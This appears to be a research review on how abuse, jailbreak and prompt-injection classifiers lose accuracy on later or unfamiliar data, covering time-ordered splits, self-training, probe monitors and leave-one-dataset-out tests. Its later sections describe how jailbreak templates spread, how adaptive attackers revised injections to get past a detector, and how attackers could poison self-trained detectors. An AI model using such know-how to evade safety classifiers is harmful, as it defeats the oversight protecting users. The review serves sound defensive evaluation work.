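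## Do classifiers of online abuse lose accuracy on later or unfamiliar posts?

Social media posts have dates and authors, so researchers can test classifiers of abusive language with the same kinds of data split they use for malware. People who write abuse also have a reason to change their wording, because platforms remove the posts their filters detect. In their review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) describe users who misspell slurs or replace them with ordinary words such as "Skype" and "banana".

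### Time-ordered tests in four languages

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, compared random and time-ordered splits on five datasets. They fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on 70% of each dataset, used another 15% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 15%. For the time-ordered split, they sorted the abusive and harmless posts separately and put the latest 15% of each in the test set. This gives both splits the same share of abuse, so prevalence can't explain a difference in F1. However, the abusive and harmless posts in the test set may cover different dates, a fault that Pendlebury and colleagues warned against.

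The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Each dataset has the name of its first author.

| Dataset | Period covered | Model | Random | Time-ordered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem (English) | 33 months | RoBERTa | 83.26 | 66.33 | −16.93 |
| Founta (English) | 10 days | RoBERTa | 88.49 | 87.99 | −0.50 |
| Sanguinetti (Italian) | 26 months | BERT | 74.85 | 65.13 | −9.72 |
| Pereira (Spanish) | 10 months | BERT | 73.44 | 72.67 | −0.77 |
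| Jiang (Chinese) | 8 years | BERT | 77.52 | 76.81 | −0.71 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the loss grows with the period a dataset covers. The Chinese data are an exception, because they cover the longest period but show almost no loss. They consist of comments on posts found with general search terms such as "feminism", so the subject stayed much the same for eight years. A simpler classifier that only counts words lost 4.5 points on the same data, which suggests that the vocabulary did change but that this barely affected BERT. Because the five datasets also differ in language, subject and method of collection, comparing them can't isolate the effect of time.

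The large loss on the Waseem data came from missed abuse, just as the losses of Android detectors came from missed malware. The best classifier in the study was a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on 11 collections of hateful and toxic text. Its recall on abusive posts fell from 84% under the random split to 40% under the date-ordered split, while its precision rose from 83% to 88%.

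Such a loss could also occur because the later test posts were harder. Jin and colleagues also tested OpenAssistant, a larger language model, with only an instruction and no training examples, so its score depends only on the test posts. Its macro-F1 was 64.26 on the random test set and 71.48 on the later one, so the later posts were easier for it. Jin and colleagues suggest that the later abuse was more explicit, since 8.4% of the later posts contained a swear word, compared with 5.6% in the random test set. One model's results can't show how hard the posts were for every classifier, but they make it unlikely that RoBERTa lost 17 points because the later posts were harder in general.

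### A cooking show and two prolific authors

Much of the later abuse in the Waseem data concerns contestants on *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show. The dataset's creators used the show as one of their search terms, and it became a major topic only in 2015, when the time-ordered test set begins. The annotators knew the contestants and labelled hostile posts about them as sexist. A classifier whose training data lacked their names tended to label the same posts harmless, unless they also contained a word such as "girls".

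Jin and colleagues removed words tied to particular topics and repeated the comparison. The score on the random split fell from 87.64 to 81.76 and the score on the time-ordered split fell less, from 74.71 to 72.11, so the gap between them shrank from 12.93 to 9.65 points. Some of the original random-split score had evidently come from topic words that appeared in both training and test posts.

The hateful posts in the same dataset also come from very few users. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, recovered 14,949 of the dataset's tweets and found that two users wrote 65% of the hateful ones. One wrote 44% of the sexist tweets and the other wrote 96% of the racist tweets. *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* (2019), which used a slightly larger copy of the data, traced the racist tweets to only five of 1,875 users. Arango and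 colleagues calculated that a program that recognised the two main users and called everyone else harmless would have an F1 of 87.

One person's posts share vocabulary, spelling and favourite targets, much as malware samples from the same family share code.

Arango and colleagues took two classifiers with excellent published results and tested them on a group-disjoint split, which kept each author's posts together. They also found a separate leak in each. Badjatiya and colleagues (2017) learned their numerical descriptions of words from the whole labelled dataset, including the test posts. Agrawal and Awekar (2018) made three copies of every hateful post before dividing the data. The table gives macro-F1.

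| Test | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Leak removed | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No author in both training and test data | 43.9 | 34.9 |

The copying affected the test set more than Arango and colleagues state. If 15% of the data goes into the test set, a hateful test post has no copy in the training data only when both of its other copies also land in the test set. The chance of that is 0.15², or about 2%, so roughly 98% of the hateful test posts also appeared in the training data. The 38% that Arango and colleagues give is the share of all hateful posts that have copies in both the training and test sets.

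The scores in the last row are not forecasts of performance in use, because the task was slightly different and the training data were very poor. The task merges racist and sexist posts into one class, and a classifier that never flagged anything would score about 32 on it. Arango and colleagues kept at least 85% of each class for training, so the person who wrote 96% of the racist tweets was always in the training set. Learning racism from one person is like learning malware from one family. A classifier trained on more varied examples might recognise new authors much better.

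They tried to provide such examples by limiting each user to 250 tweets per class and adding 1,430 hateful tweets from another dataset. With no shared authors, the two classifiers now scored 78.4 and 75.8. But about half of the hateful tweets, and none of the harmless ones, came from the second dataset, so the classifiers could have scored higher by recognising the source.

A test on a third dataset avoids this problem, and it showed a smaller improvement. Macro-F1 rose from 47.5 to 51.6 for one classifier and from 47.2 to 54.1 for the other. Their F1 on hateful posts rose from about 21 to 53 and 62, but 42% of the posts in that dataset are hateful, so flagging every post would give an F1 of 59. Classifiers often do poorly on unfamiliar datasets. Yin and Zubiaga cite a study in which BERT lost between 2 and 30 points when it was trained on one dataset and tested on another, although the definition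 of hateful often differs between such datasets.

Shared authors may also account for part of the 17 points that RoBERTa lost when the data were split by date. If a prolific author stopped posting before 2015, a random split would put that person's posts in both the training and test sets, while a split by date would put them only in the training set. Jin and colleagues studied changes of topic but not of author, so nobody knows how much of the loss comes from each. Either way, the loss reflects how the Waseem data were collected as well as how fast abusive language changes.

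As with malware, some overlap is legitimate, because the same users keep posting on a platform. But researchers often can't check the amount of overlap, because most datasets leave out user names. Arango and colleagues asked the organisers of the third dataset which tweets shared an author. The organisers declined, citing privacy and the view that detection should focus on language rather than users.

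### Splits built from a model's own representations

Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, made unfamiliar test sets without using dates or user names. They trained a language model to detect hate speech and recorded its representation of each post, the list of numbers it uses to classify the post. An algorithm then grouped posts with similar representations into clusters. In the harder variant, the test set starts with the cluster farthest from the others and adds its neighbours until it holds 10% of the posts, with the same share of each label as the training set.

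On Reddit data, four models had an F1 of about 82 for hateful posts under random splits, but most scores were between 0 and 25 under the harsher split. On a second dataset, from Twitter and the social network Gab, scores fell to chance or below. Models trained on the second dataset's split data still did as well as usual on a separate random sample, so the training posts were adequate for learning the task. Splits made with one model were also hard for the others.

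Züfle and colleagues say that these scores probably underestimate performance in use, just as random splits often overestimate it. In a plot of one split, the test posts came from a region between the hateful and the harmless posts, where the labels were mixed. This suggests that the method tends to select borderline cases, which would make the test harder as well as less familiar and could explain the underestimate. The splits are most similar to the Hard splits for malware, which Patel and colleagues also built by looking for combinations that a detector would handle badly.

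### A random day of Twitter

Hate speech datasets rarely resemble the posts a platform receives, because researchers search for slurs or known offenders to find enough hateful examples. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, instead randomly sampled all tweets posted on 21 September 2022. They drew 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neutral.

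They measured average precision, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and random guessing scores about the share of posts that are hateful. The table compares Perspective API, Google's free service for rating how toxic a comment is, with the publicly available classifier that did best in each language on the random day. "Academic" means a sample from all the existing hate speech datasets in that language.

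| Language | Public classifier, academic | Perspective, academic | Public classifier, random day | Perspective, random day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 25.8 | 18.7 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| English | 38.2 | 52.9 or 58.9 | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| French | 35.7 | 40.1 | 16.0 | 37.7 |
| German | 64.3 | 53.6 | 19.3 | 18.8 |
| Indonesian | 90.2 | 65.5 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Portuguese | 18.7 | 30.9 | 3.1 | 14.5 |
| Spanish | 54.9 | 50.9 | 11.6 | 34.1 |
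| Turkish | 32.1 | 31.4 | 1.9 | 6.5 |

(The paper gives two figures for Perspective on English academic data.)

As with Android detectors, which system looked best depended on the test. In Arabic, Indonesian, Spanish and Turkish, the public classifier scored higher on academic data, but Perspective scored higher on the random day. Spanish is the clearest case, because both differences are well outside the margin of error. Another Spanish classifier scored even higher on academic data, at 72.6, but only 8.2 on the random day. Tonneau and colleagues also cite evaluations from 2022 and 2024 in which academic classifiers outperformed Perspective on the usual datasets.

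Tonneau and colleagues say Perspective did better because its developers designed it to work on unfamiliar text and updated it from time to time. Leakage probably also contributed to the reversal. The public classifiers were trained on published hate speech datasets, and the academic sample came from a pool of all such datasets, so it may well include posts the classifiers were trained on. That would help explain why the Indonesian classifier scored 90.2 on academic data and 3.5 on the random day.

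Perspective did not lead on tweets from Nigeria, where it had an average precision of 8.6, compared with 30.9 for a classifier trained on Nigerian tweets. But Tonneau and colleagues partly based their definition of hate speech on the one used by that classifier's developers, so part of its advantage may come from the labels.

### Rare hate or unfamiliar hate?

Averaged over all models, languages and countries, average precision was 40% on academic data and 9.4% on tweets from a random day. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that academic datasets greatly overestimate performance in use. They are right about precision, but precision tends to fall when hateful content is rarer, and only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful on average. The drop therefore doesn't show that the classifiers failed on unfamiliar content.

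Their results on human review allow a rough separation of the two effects. For most languages and countries, moderators who reviewed the 1% of tweets with the highest scores would find 20% to 40% of the hateful ones. Reviewing the top 10% would usually find 70% to 90%. Take the middle of each range and a prevalence of 0.7%. The implied false positive rates are about 0.8% and 9.5%, and they make it possible to calculate the precision of the same classifier on a test set with more hate:

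| Recall | False positive rate | Precision, 0.7% hateful | Precision, 20% hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% | 21% | 90% |
| 80% | 9.5% | 6% | 68% |

In four of the five datasets used by Arango and colleagues and by Züfle and colleagues, between 24% and 42% of posts are hateful, and in the fifth about 6% are. The rarity of hateful posts alone could therefore produce a fall as large as the one that Tonneau and colleagues observed. The random day may even have been easier to classify in one respect, because most random tweets look nothing like hate speech, whereas the harmless posts in academic datasets often contain the slurs that researchers searched for. The calculation can't show exactly how much of the fall is due to rarity, because it uses broad ranges and the combined academic datasets may have a different share of hate.

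There is separate evidence that classifiers do worse on unfamiliar content. Attacks on political groups were common on the random day but scarce in most academic datasets. In 10 of the 12 samples, these attacks were over-represented among the hateful tweets that the best classifiers missed. Tonneau and colleagues also compared the targets of hate in each sample with those covered in academic datasets. Average precision was higher in samples where the targets matched more closely, with a correlation of 0.76. The amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance.

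The correlation of 0.76 has the same weakness as the overall fall, because prevalence varied too. India had the highest average precision (42.9%) and a good match of targets, but also the highest share of hateful tweets (1.7%, compared with 0.4% in the English sample). Comparing recall at a fixed false positive rate would remove the effect of prevalence. Small numbers would still limit the comparison, since the Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets.

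The false alarms came from confusing insults with hate. On average, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but did not attack a group. Such tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, so a classifier that makes this mistake will have low precision on a real platform even if the insults are familiar.

### New meanings and newer language models

Some words gain an abusive meaning while keeping their ordinary one. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) searched more than 21,000 candidate terms for English words of this kind and kept 19, including "snowflake" and "ratchet". Each word had to appear both in newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. A filter that blocked these words would also block posts about weather and tools. The lexicon doesn't measure how often classifiers misjudge such words, but it could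 help build a test.

Newer training data can help with changes of this sort. According to Jin and colleagues, a 2020 study of Italian posts about immigrants by Florio and colleagues found that adding training posts from closer to the test period greatly improved performance, while adding more posts regardless of date did not.

Large language models can classify posts from an instruction alone, so they don't need a labelled dataset that goes out of date. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o had the best average, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022. Most models declined similarly, which *Hatevolution* attributes to reliance on older meanings of words.

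A change in the share of hateful posts explains most of GPT-4o's decline. One of the weakest models, FLAN-T5-small, caught no hateful posts in any year and appears to have called every post harmless. If h is the share of harmless posts, such a model's F1 on harmless posts is

F1 = 2h / (1 + h)

Its scores were 0.67 for 2017 and 0.83 for 2022, which give an h of 0.50 and 0.71, so hateful posts fell from about half of the test data to 29%. With these shares, GPT-4o's published F1 scores imply a recall of about 0.81 in both years and a false positive rate that rose from about 0.31 to 0.36. If neither rate had changed, its F1 on hateful posts would still have fallen to about 0.64. Only the remaining drop of about 0.04 reflects worse classification.

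GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, so it had probably seen the slang of every year in the test. That small loss therefore doesn't measure how well it classifies posts written after its training ended. A fair test of ageing would use such posts, with the same share of hateful posts in each period.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested the effect of new words more directly, using 341 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair have the same meaning, but one contains a recent coinage such as "doomscrolling". Six of the 20 models gave the two sentences different labels in more than 10% of the pairs. The rate was 9.4% for GPT-4o and 2.9% for Perspective. A changed label may be a correction, so these rates measure instability rather than lost accuracy.

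The models' ranking on the Reddit posts was also only weakly related to their ranking on four standard hate speech benchmarks. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to −0.28, but with so few models, none was clearly different from zero. The models date from 2024 or earlier, as do the two small language models that Tonneau and colleagues tested, so none of these scores measures what current models can do.

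Researchers will be unable to repeat the comparisons with Perspective after 31 December 2026, when the service will close, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which Perspective's ratings shifted enough between evaluation periods to change the ranking of the models under test. A difference between Perspective scores from different years may therefore reflect changes in the service as well as in the posts.

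## Do jailbreak detectors get worse as months pass?

Jailbreak templates spread much as malware does, with people posting ones that work and others reusing them until the developer trains the model to refuse. A detector trained in spring may therefore have to classify different templates by winter. Measuring this effect requires dated prompts, which most jailbreak datasets lack. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a dataset collected at a single moment can't show drift, however researchers split it.

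Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's prompts and measured its performance on the other nine months.

### How the prompts got their dates

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted templates and voted on whether they worked. The site recorded votes but not how often people used each template, so Piet and colleagues had to simulate use. From 188 archived copies of the site they took the vote counts of 76 templates, and they estimated the counts for the days in between. Then they drew ten jailbreaks for each day, choosing at random between two rules for each draw. If template i has v_i net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) on that day and is gaining them at a rate of v_i′, its chance of selection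 is

- v_i / Σ_j v_j under the first rule, which represents novices who pick something well known
- v_i′ / Σ_j v_j′ under the second, which represents experienced users who follow trends

Templates with a negative value count as zero. A template can't appear before its peak day, the day it received the most net votes. Two of the 76 templates never appeared.

The other 900 or so jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection of dated prompts from Discord, Reddit and similar sites. Its labels were too poor to use as is, so the researchers discarded 1,036 role-plays written for one story, checked the remaining 1,638 prompts by hand, and kept those that would work with any request. Most templates from both sources came without a request, so the researchers gave each jailbreak a different harmful request from three existing lists.

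The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a set of dated conversations with a public chatbot. To find any jailbreaks among them, the researchers had a language model answer every prompt. They then read the 1,200 prompts whose answers a moderation service had flagged, found 54 jailbreaks and relabelled them.

### Nine months without an update

The detector is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. Soon after training it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, and nine months later it missed 5.5%. The table compares its recall, in percent, with that of detectors retrained every week.

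| Detector | Whole period, 1% false positives | Whole period, 0.1% false positives | Last month, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0 | 95.8 | 94.5 |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8 | 99.7 | – |

The loss is much smaller than those of the Android detectors, but it still means 27 times as many missed jailbreaks as at the start. Whether it matters depends on how many attempts a user can make, because someone who can try many templates needs only one to get through.

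The size of the gap between the fixed and retrained detectors is fairly certain. Piet and colleagues ran the whole-period comparison ten times and report a margin of plus or minus two percentage points for the fixed detector, while the gap is 3.9 points at the lower false positive rate. The month-by-month course of the decline is less certain, because the last-month figures come from a single run and the dataset averages only about 2,000 harmless prompts a month. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, that allows about two false alarms, so a few unusual prompts could noticeably change the threshold and the recall.

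### Training a detector on its own labels

Retraining on human labels is expensive, because people would have to read every prompt. In self-training, the detector does the labelling:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the detector learns from them.
2. The detector labels the prompts that arrive during the next week.
3. The developer adds those prompts to the training data as if all the labels were correct, and retrains the detector.
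4. The new detector labels the following week's prompts, and the cycle repeats.

Training each new jailbreak detector on the previous detector's labels worked as well as using human labels, whereas Allix and colleagues lost either recall or precision when they tried something similar with Android malware. Piet and colleagues attribute the jailbreak result to slow drift. If a new jailbreak template appears 20 times in a week and the detector catches 18 of them, most of the new labels are right and the next detector learns to recognise the template. If it catches only four, the other 16 enter the training data labelled as harmless, and the next detector learns to ignore the template.

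Self-training therefore needs a good detector to start with. In another experiment, the researchers provided human labels for only the first week. This table gives the recall, in percent, over the whole period.

| Retraining | Own labels, 1% false positives | Own labels, 0.3% false positives | Human labels, 0.3% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Weekly | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
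| Monthly | 96.7 | 95.6 | 99.8 |
| Every two months | 96.3 | 95.5 | 99.6 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, every detector retrained on its own labels did worse than the one that was not retrained. At 0.3%, weekly self-training helped, but monthly self-training gave almost no benefit. Infrequent retraining does not cause the failure by itself, since a detector that started with a full month of human labels and then retrained monthly on its own labels still caught 99.7% of jailbreaks in the last month of data.

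The researchers also tried to save computing time by retraining only on the half of the data about which the detector was least certain. Recall at a false positive rate of 1% fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the score with no retraining. Active learning for malware also concentrates on uncertain items, but people label them. In self-training the detector labels them itself, and these are the items it is most likely to label wrongly.

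One of the designs that needs less compute resembles a probe, because the researchers left Llama-3.2-3B unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it. With a month of initial labels and a false positive rate of 1%, its recall was 96.4% without updates, 95.6% with self-training and 99.9% with human labels. Self-training therefore may not keep probes current.

Self-training also fails on attacks unlike anything in the training data. The researchers tested the self-trained detector on jailbreaks from GCG and AutoDAN, two programs that search automatically for text that makes a model comply. It caught 12% of the GCG jailbreaks and 9% of the AutoDAN ones.

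For such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second system that ignores wording. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the reusable part of the prompt from the request and tries that part with ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it flags the prompt as a jailbreak. It caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts. On the main dataset, it caught 81.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. The trained detector did much better, but the researchers report that the second system's performance stayed constant over the ten months.

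### Is the measured decay too small or too large?

Reused templates probably make the decay look too small. About three quarters of the jailbreaks come from 74 templates, averaging about 40 prompts each. A template popular in the first month can keep appearing until December, so the training and test data share templates even though they are split by date.

The fixed detector missed 5.5% of the last month's jailbreaks overall. If it still misses only 0.2% of those built on templates it knows, its miss rate on new templates depends on how common they are. It would be about 11% if half of the month's jailbreaks use new templates, and about 27% if only a fifth do. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), which left one type of jailbreak at a time out of training, supports the idea that training on related templates helps a detector catch new ones. Its classifier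 caught nearly all the jailbreaks of a missing type if similar types remained, and its recall dropped most for the type least like the others.

Some reuse is realistic because people copy old templates. But votes on JailbreakChat accumulate, so a template can keep a high total after developers have trained their models to refuse it. Real users would presumably abandon such a template sooner than the simulated users do.

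The peak-day rule may have the opposite effect and exaggerate the decay. If people were already using a template in March but its use peaked in June, the template is missing from the training data and later appears as new. The fixed detector might have learned it if the dataset had included its early use.

The jailbreaks and the harmless prompts also come from different sources. In every month, nearly every jailbreak contains a harmful request from the same three undated lists, while the harmless prompts are ordinary chatbot conversations. A detector can therefore rely partly on the style and subject of the requests, which don't change over time as the jailbreak templates do. Giving each jailbreak a different request keeps the detector from memorising exact sentences, but not from learning their style and subject. Tegegn and Rubin found with Android apps that a clue to the source can hide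 drift. The 54 jailbreaks found in WildChat share a source with the harmless prompts, so reporting recall on them separately would be a useful but rough check.

Piet and colleagues had a good reason to leave out JailbreakHub's own harmless prompts, which came from role-play forums and don't represent normal use. But those are also the prompts a detector would most easily confuse with jailbreaks, so leaving them out probably raised all the scores.

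The researchers also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. The templates of 2023 changed partly because developers kept training their chatbots to refuse the old ones. Nobody was writing templates to get past this detector. Attackers who could test their prompts against it would probably make it fail faster. They could also damage self-training, since each jailbreak the detector misses enters the training data labeled harmless.

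*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much adaptation by attackers can matter. Its detector, which protected an AI agent that reads web pages, blocked 94.5% of pages containing prompt injections in their original wording. When an automated attacker could revise each injection up to 64 times in response to the agent's behaviour, it succeeded on 84% of tasks, compared with 94% without the detector. This loss of protection was far larger than the one over nine months of JailbreaksOverTime, even though no time passed and no new training data were involved.

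The design probably understates how quickly a fixed detector would have decayed in 2023, though nobody has measured by how much. The dataset also includes only single-message templates written by people. Attacks spread over several messages may change at a different rate.

### Nobody has compared the two splits

Piet and colleagues measured how a fixed detector's performance decayed over time. They did not compare a random split with a time-ordered one, so their results don't show how much a random split inflates the scores of jailbreak detectors. There appears to be no published study that scores a misuse classifier under both splits of the same dataset.

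Recall can't exceed 100%, so their figures limit how much a random split could inflate it on this dataset. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector retrained weekly catches 99.7% of jailbreaks, so a random split could overstate its recall by at most 0.3 points. For a detector that is never updated, the limit is 4.2 points over the whole period. These limits are low partly because the task is easy, and a dataset with more varied jailbreaks could leave room for much more inflation.

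The BrowseSafe++ dataset would allow a direct comparison. It contains injections that a commercial browsing agent encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026, of which 30,552 distinct ones have dates and consistent labels. Each page with an injection has a matching copy without it, which avoids most of the source confounding found in JailbreaksOverTime. Chen and colleagues suggest testing detectors on injections that appeared after a chosen date, but they report results for only one split into training and test pages.

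They give two signs that the attacks changed. The first is that new combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal appeared every quarter, including 42 in the first quarter of 2026 and 72 in the second. This is weak evidence, because rare combinations would keep turning up in a growing sample even if the attacks never changed. The number of new combinations per thousand injections also fell, from 21 in the last quarter of 2025 to 5 in the third quarter of 2026. The second, more convincing sign is that injections trying to give the agent a different role rose from 21% to 35% of the total over the same period. The dataset may still understate change, because it includes only injections from pages that an existing classifier or a fixed list of text patterns picked out.

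Two other recent papers bear on the question but don't answer it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model that the company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. By the end of June, the researchers had selected six threats that were getting past it. Three were new jailbreak techniques. The other three were kinds of harm that it had not previously covered, so they reflect a wider definition of harm as much as a change in what users sent. Because the researchers selected these threats for getting past the model, the six cases can't be used to calculate how quickly it got worse.

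*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests an alarm that compares a classifier's recent scores with its earlier ones. The alarm needs no labels, which is useful because companies seldom learn quickly which prompts their classifiers misjudged. One test condition is a shift over time, but the shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so the alarm could be responding only to the larger share of harmful prompts. Leong says the experiment doesn't measure lost accuracy.

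### When the monitored model changes

Time can also affect a classifier through updates to the model it monitors. A probe takes the chatbot's activations as input, and an update can change those activations even if users send the same prompts as before. In the notation of the first section, P(X) then changes for the probe. It stays the same for a guard model that reads only the user's prompt.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much change such a classifier can tolerate, though they studied toxic comments rather than jailbreaks. They used language models to turn 10,000 comments into embeddings, lists of about 900 to 1,000 numbers that represent a text, and trained a simple classifier on them. When they altered the embeddings of the test comments without retraining the classifier, its AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, no better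 than guessing. In 72% of its errors, the classifier gave its wrong answer a probability above 0.8, so an operator watching only its confidence might not notice the failure.

The paper describes the change that caused this collapse as about 2% of the embedding's length, or a rotation of one degree. Its formula implies a much larger change. Each embedding has a length of 1, and the researchers add random noise with a standard deviation of σ to each number separately. With σ = 0.02 and 896 numbers, the total length of the noise is about

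0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

This is 60% of the embedding's length and rotates it by about 31 degrees. With σ = 0.01, the rotation is about 17 degrees, and the AUC fell by less than 5%. By this calculation, the classifier withstood a fairly large change before it failed.

The paper reports that AUC fell to near chance even in a version of the experiment where the researchers moved every embedding by the same amount in the same direction. This result, too, is hard to reconcile with the method. Such a move shifts all of a linear classifier's scores almost equally, so it barely changes their order, and AUC depends only on that order.

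All of these changes were simulated, and Sahoo and colleagues say it is an open question how large the changes are in real model updates. They sensibly advise retraining and retesting such classifiers after every update, because an update can change activations in ways nobody has checked. But the experiment doesn't show that ordinary updates break the classifiers.

### The date in the system prompt

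A probe's input can change even if nobody updates the model. Software often inserts today's date into a chatbot's system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the user's message. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tests whether the date affects probes that flag harmful prompts and jailbreaks.

They trained probes on each of the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B with the date set to 26 April 2026, and chose thresholds that gave a 1% false positive rate on separate prompts. Then they ran the same 2,556 test prompts with 25 other dates. The table gives averages over the deeper half of the layers for the simpler of their two probe types.

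| Date in the system prompt | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2026, used in training | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Nine other dates from 2024 to 2026 | 1.4–2.6% | 0.8–1.3% |
| Eight dates from 2024 to 2026 that most changed the model's output | 3.7–4.4% | 0.55–0.60% |
| 28 September 1963 | 0.5% | 11.6% |

For most realistic dates, the probes worked about as well as for the training date. Misses increased only for the eight dates that the researchers had selected for their large effect on the model, all from mid-December or mid-January. False positives fell for the same dates, so the probes were giving lower scores to both harmful and harmless prompts, which has much the same effect as raising the threshold. A lower threshold might recover much of the lost recall.

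The numbers are also small, since the test set contains 346 harmful prompts without a jailbreak and a rise from 2.4% to 4.4% means about seven more misses per probe. Zahran and colleagues chose to average over the deeper layers after seeing the results, and they caution that eight dates from two parts of the calendar are not eight independent tests.

The probes missed at most 0.3% of jailbreaks on any date, but a leak may have made this part of the test easier. The researchers meant to keep all versions of a request in the same part of the data. But for 186 test jailbreaks, the original request also appeared in the training data, because the records for two of the attack methods listed a disguised version as the original.

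Unlike the decay in JailbreaksOverTime, this effect doesn't have to grow with time. A probe could miss more harmful prompts in January and recover in February. A developer who tests it on a single day wouldn't notice. Splitting the prompts randomly or by time wouldn't reveal the effect either if every prompt ran with the same date.

The date can also affect the labels. When Zahran and colleagues reran 786 jailbreaks that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B, between 15% and 32% failed under each of eight other realistic dates. The contents of a dataset that includes only successful jailbreaks therefore depend partly on the day its creators tested them.

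The researchers recommend fixing the date during evaluations and recording it with the results. This makes a test repeatable, but a chatbot in daily use usually needs the real date. Its developer could train the probe and set the probe's threshold on prompts with many dates, though an experiment with one training date can't test how well that would work.

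## Do misuse classifiers work on datasets they were not trained on?

Most collections of jailbreaks and prompt injections have no dates, but researchers know which dataset each prompt came from, so they can split the prompts by dataset instead. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, they train a classifier on all the datasets but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious.

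### Four language models and 18 datasets

Fomin's classifiers are logistic regression probes that turn a model's activations at the end of the user's message into a score from 0 to 1. Prompts count as malicious if they request harmful content, attempt a jailbreak or prompt injection, or try to extract secrets such as a password. Fomin merged two password datasets that share a system prompt, which left 17 datasets for the test.

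The table compares this test with five-fold cross-validation, in which prompts from every dataset appear in both the training and test data.

| Language model | Cross-validation AUC | Leave-one-dataset-out AUC | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

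Fomin reported these gaps, which differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded AUCs. An AUC of 0.996 means that a random malicious prompt scores below a random harmless one about once in 250 comparisons. At 0.912, this happens about once in 11.

For each of the six datasets with official test sets, Fomin compared the accuracy of two Llama-3.1-8B probes, one trained on other prompts from the same dataset and one trained without them. All figures except the gaps are percentages.

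| Dataset | Contents | Malicious | Dataset in training | Dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and injections | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron | Company emails | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| SafeGuard | Context manipulation | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |
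| Deepset | Injections | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |

Enron contains only harmless emails, so every error on it is a false positive, and the false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. Mosscap contains only attacks, so accuracy on it equals recall. The two accuracy columns use different prompts, because Fomin took the first from the official test sets and the second from samples of up to about 10,000 prompts per dataset. Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, too few to distinguish a 2.5-point gap from no gap.

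Cross-validation also did not show which attacks a probe would miss. InjecAgent is a dataset of injections hidden in the output of software tools. When Fomin left it out of training, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of its attacks and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

### What a prompt's dataset reveals

Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless. This is source confounding, and some of the clues to a prompt's source are obvious. Every Mosscap prompt comes with the same system prompt, which tells the model to protect the password LIGHTHOUSE. A classifier that recognised this text would label all 10,114 Mosscap prompts correctly without using anything the user wrote.

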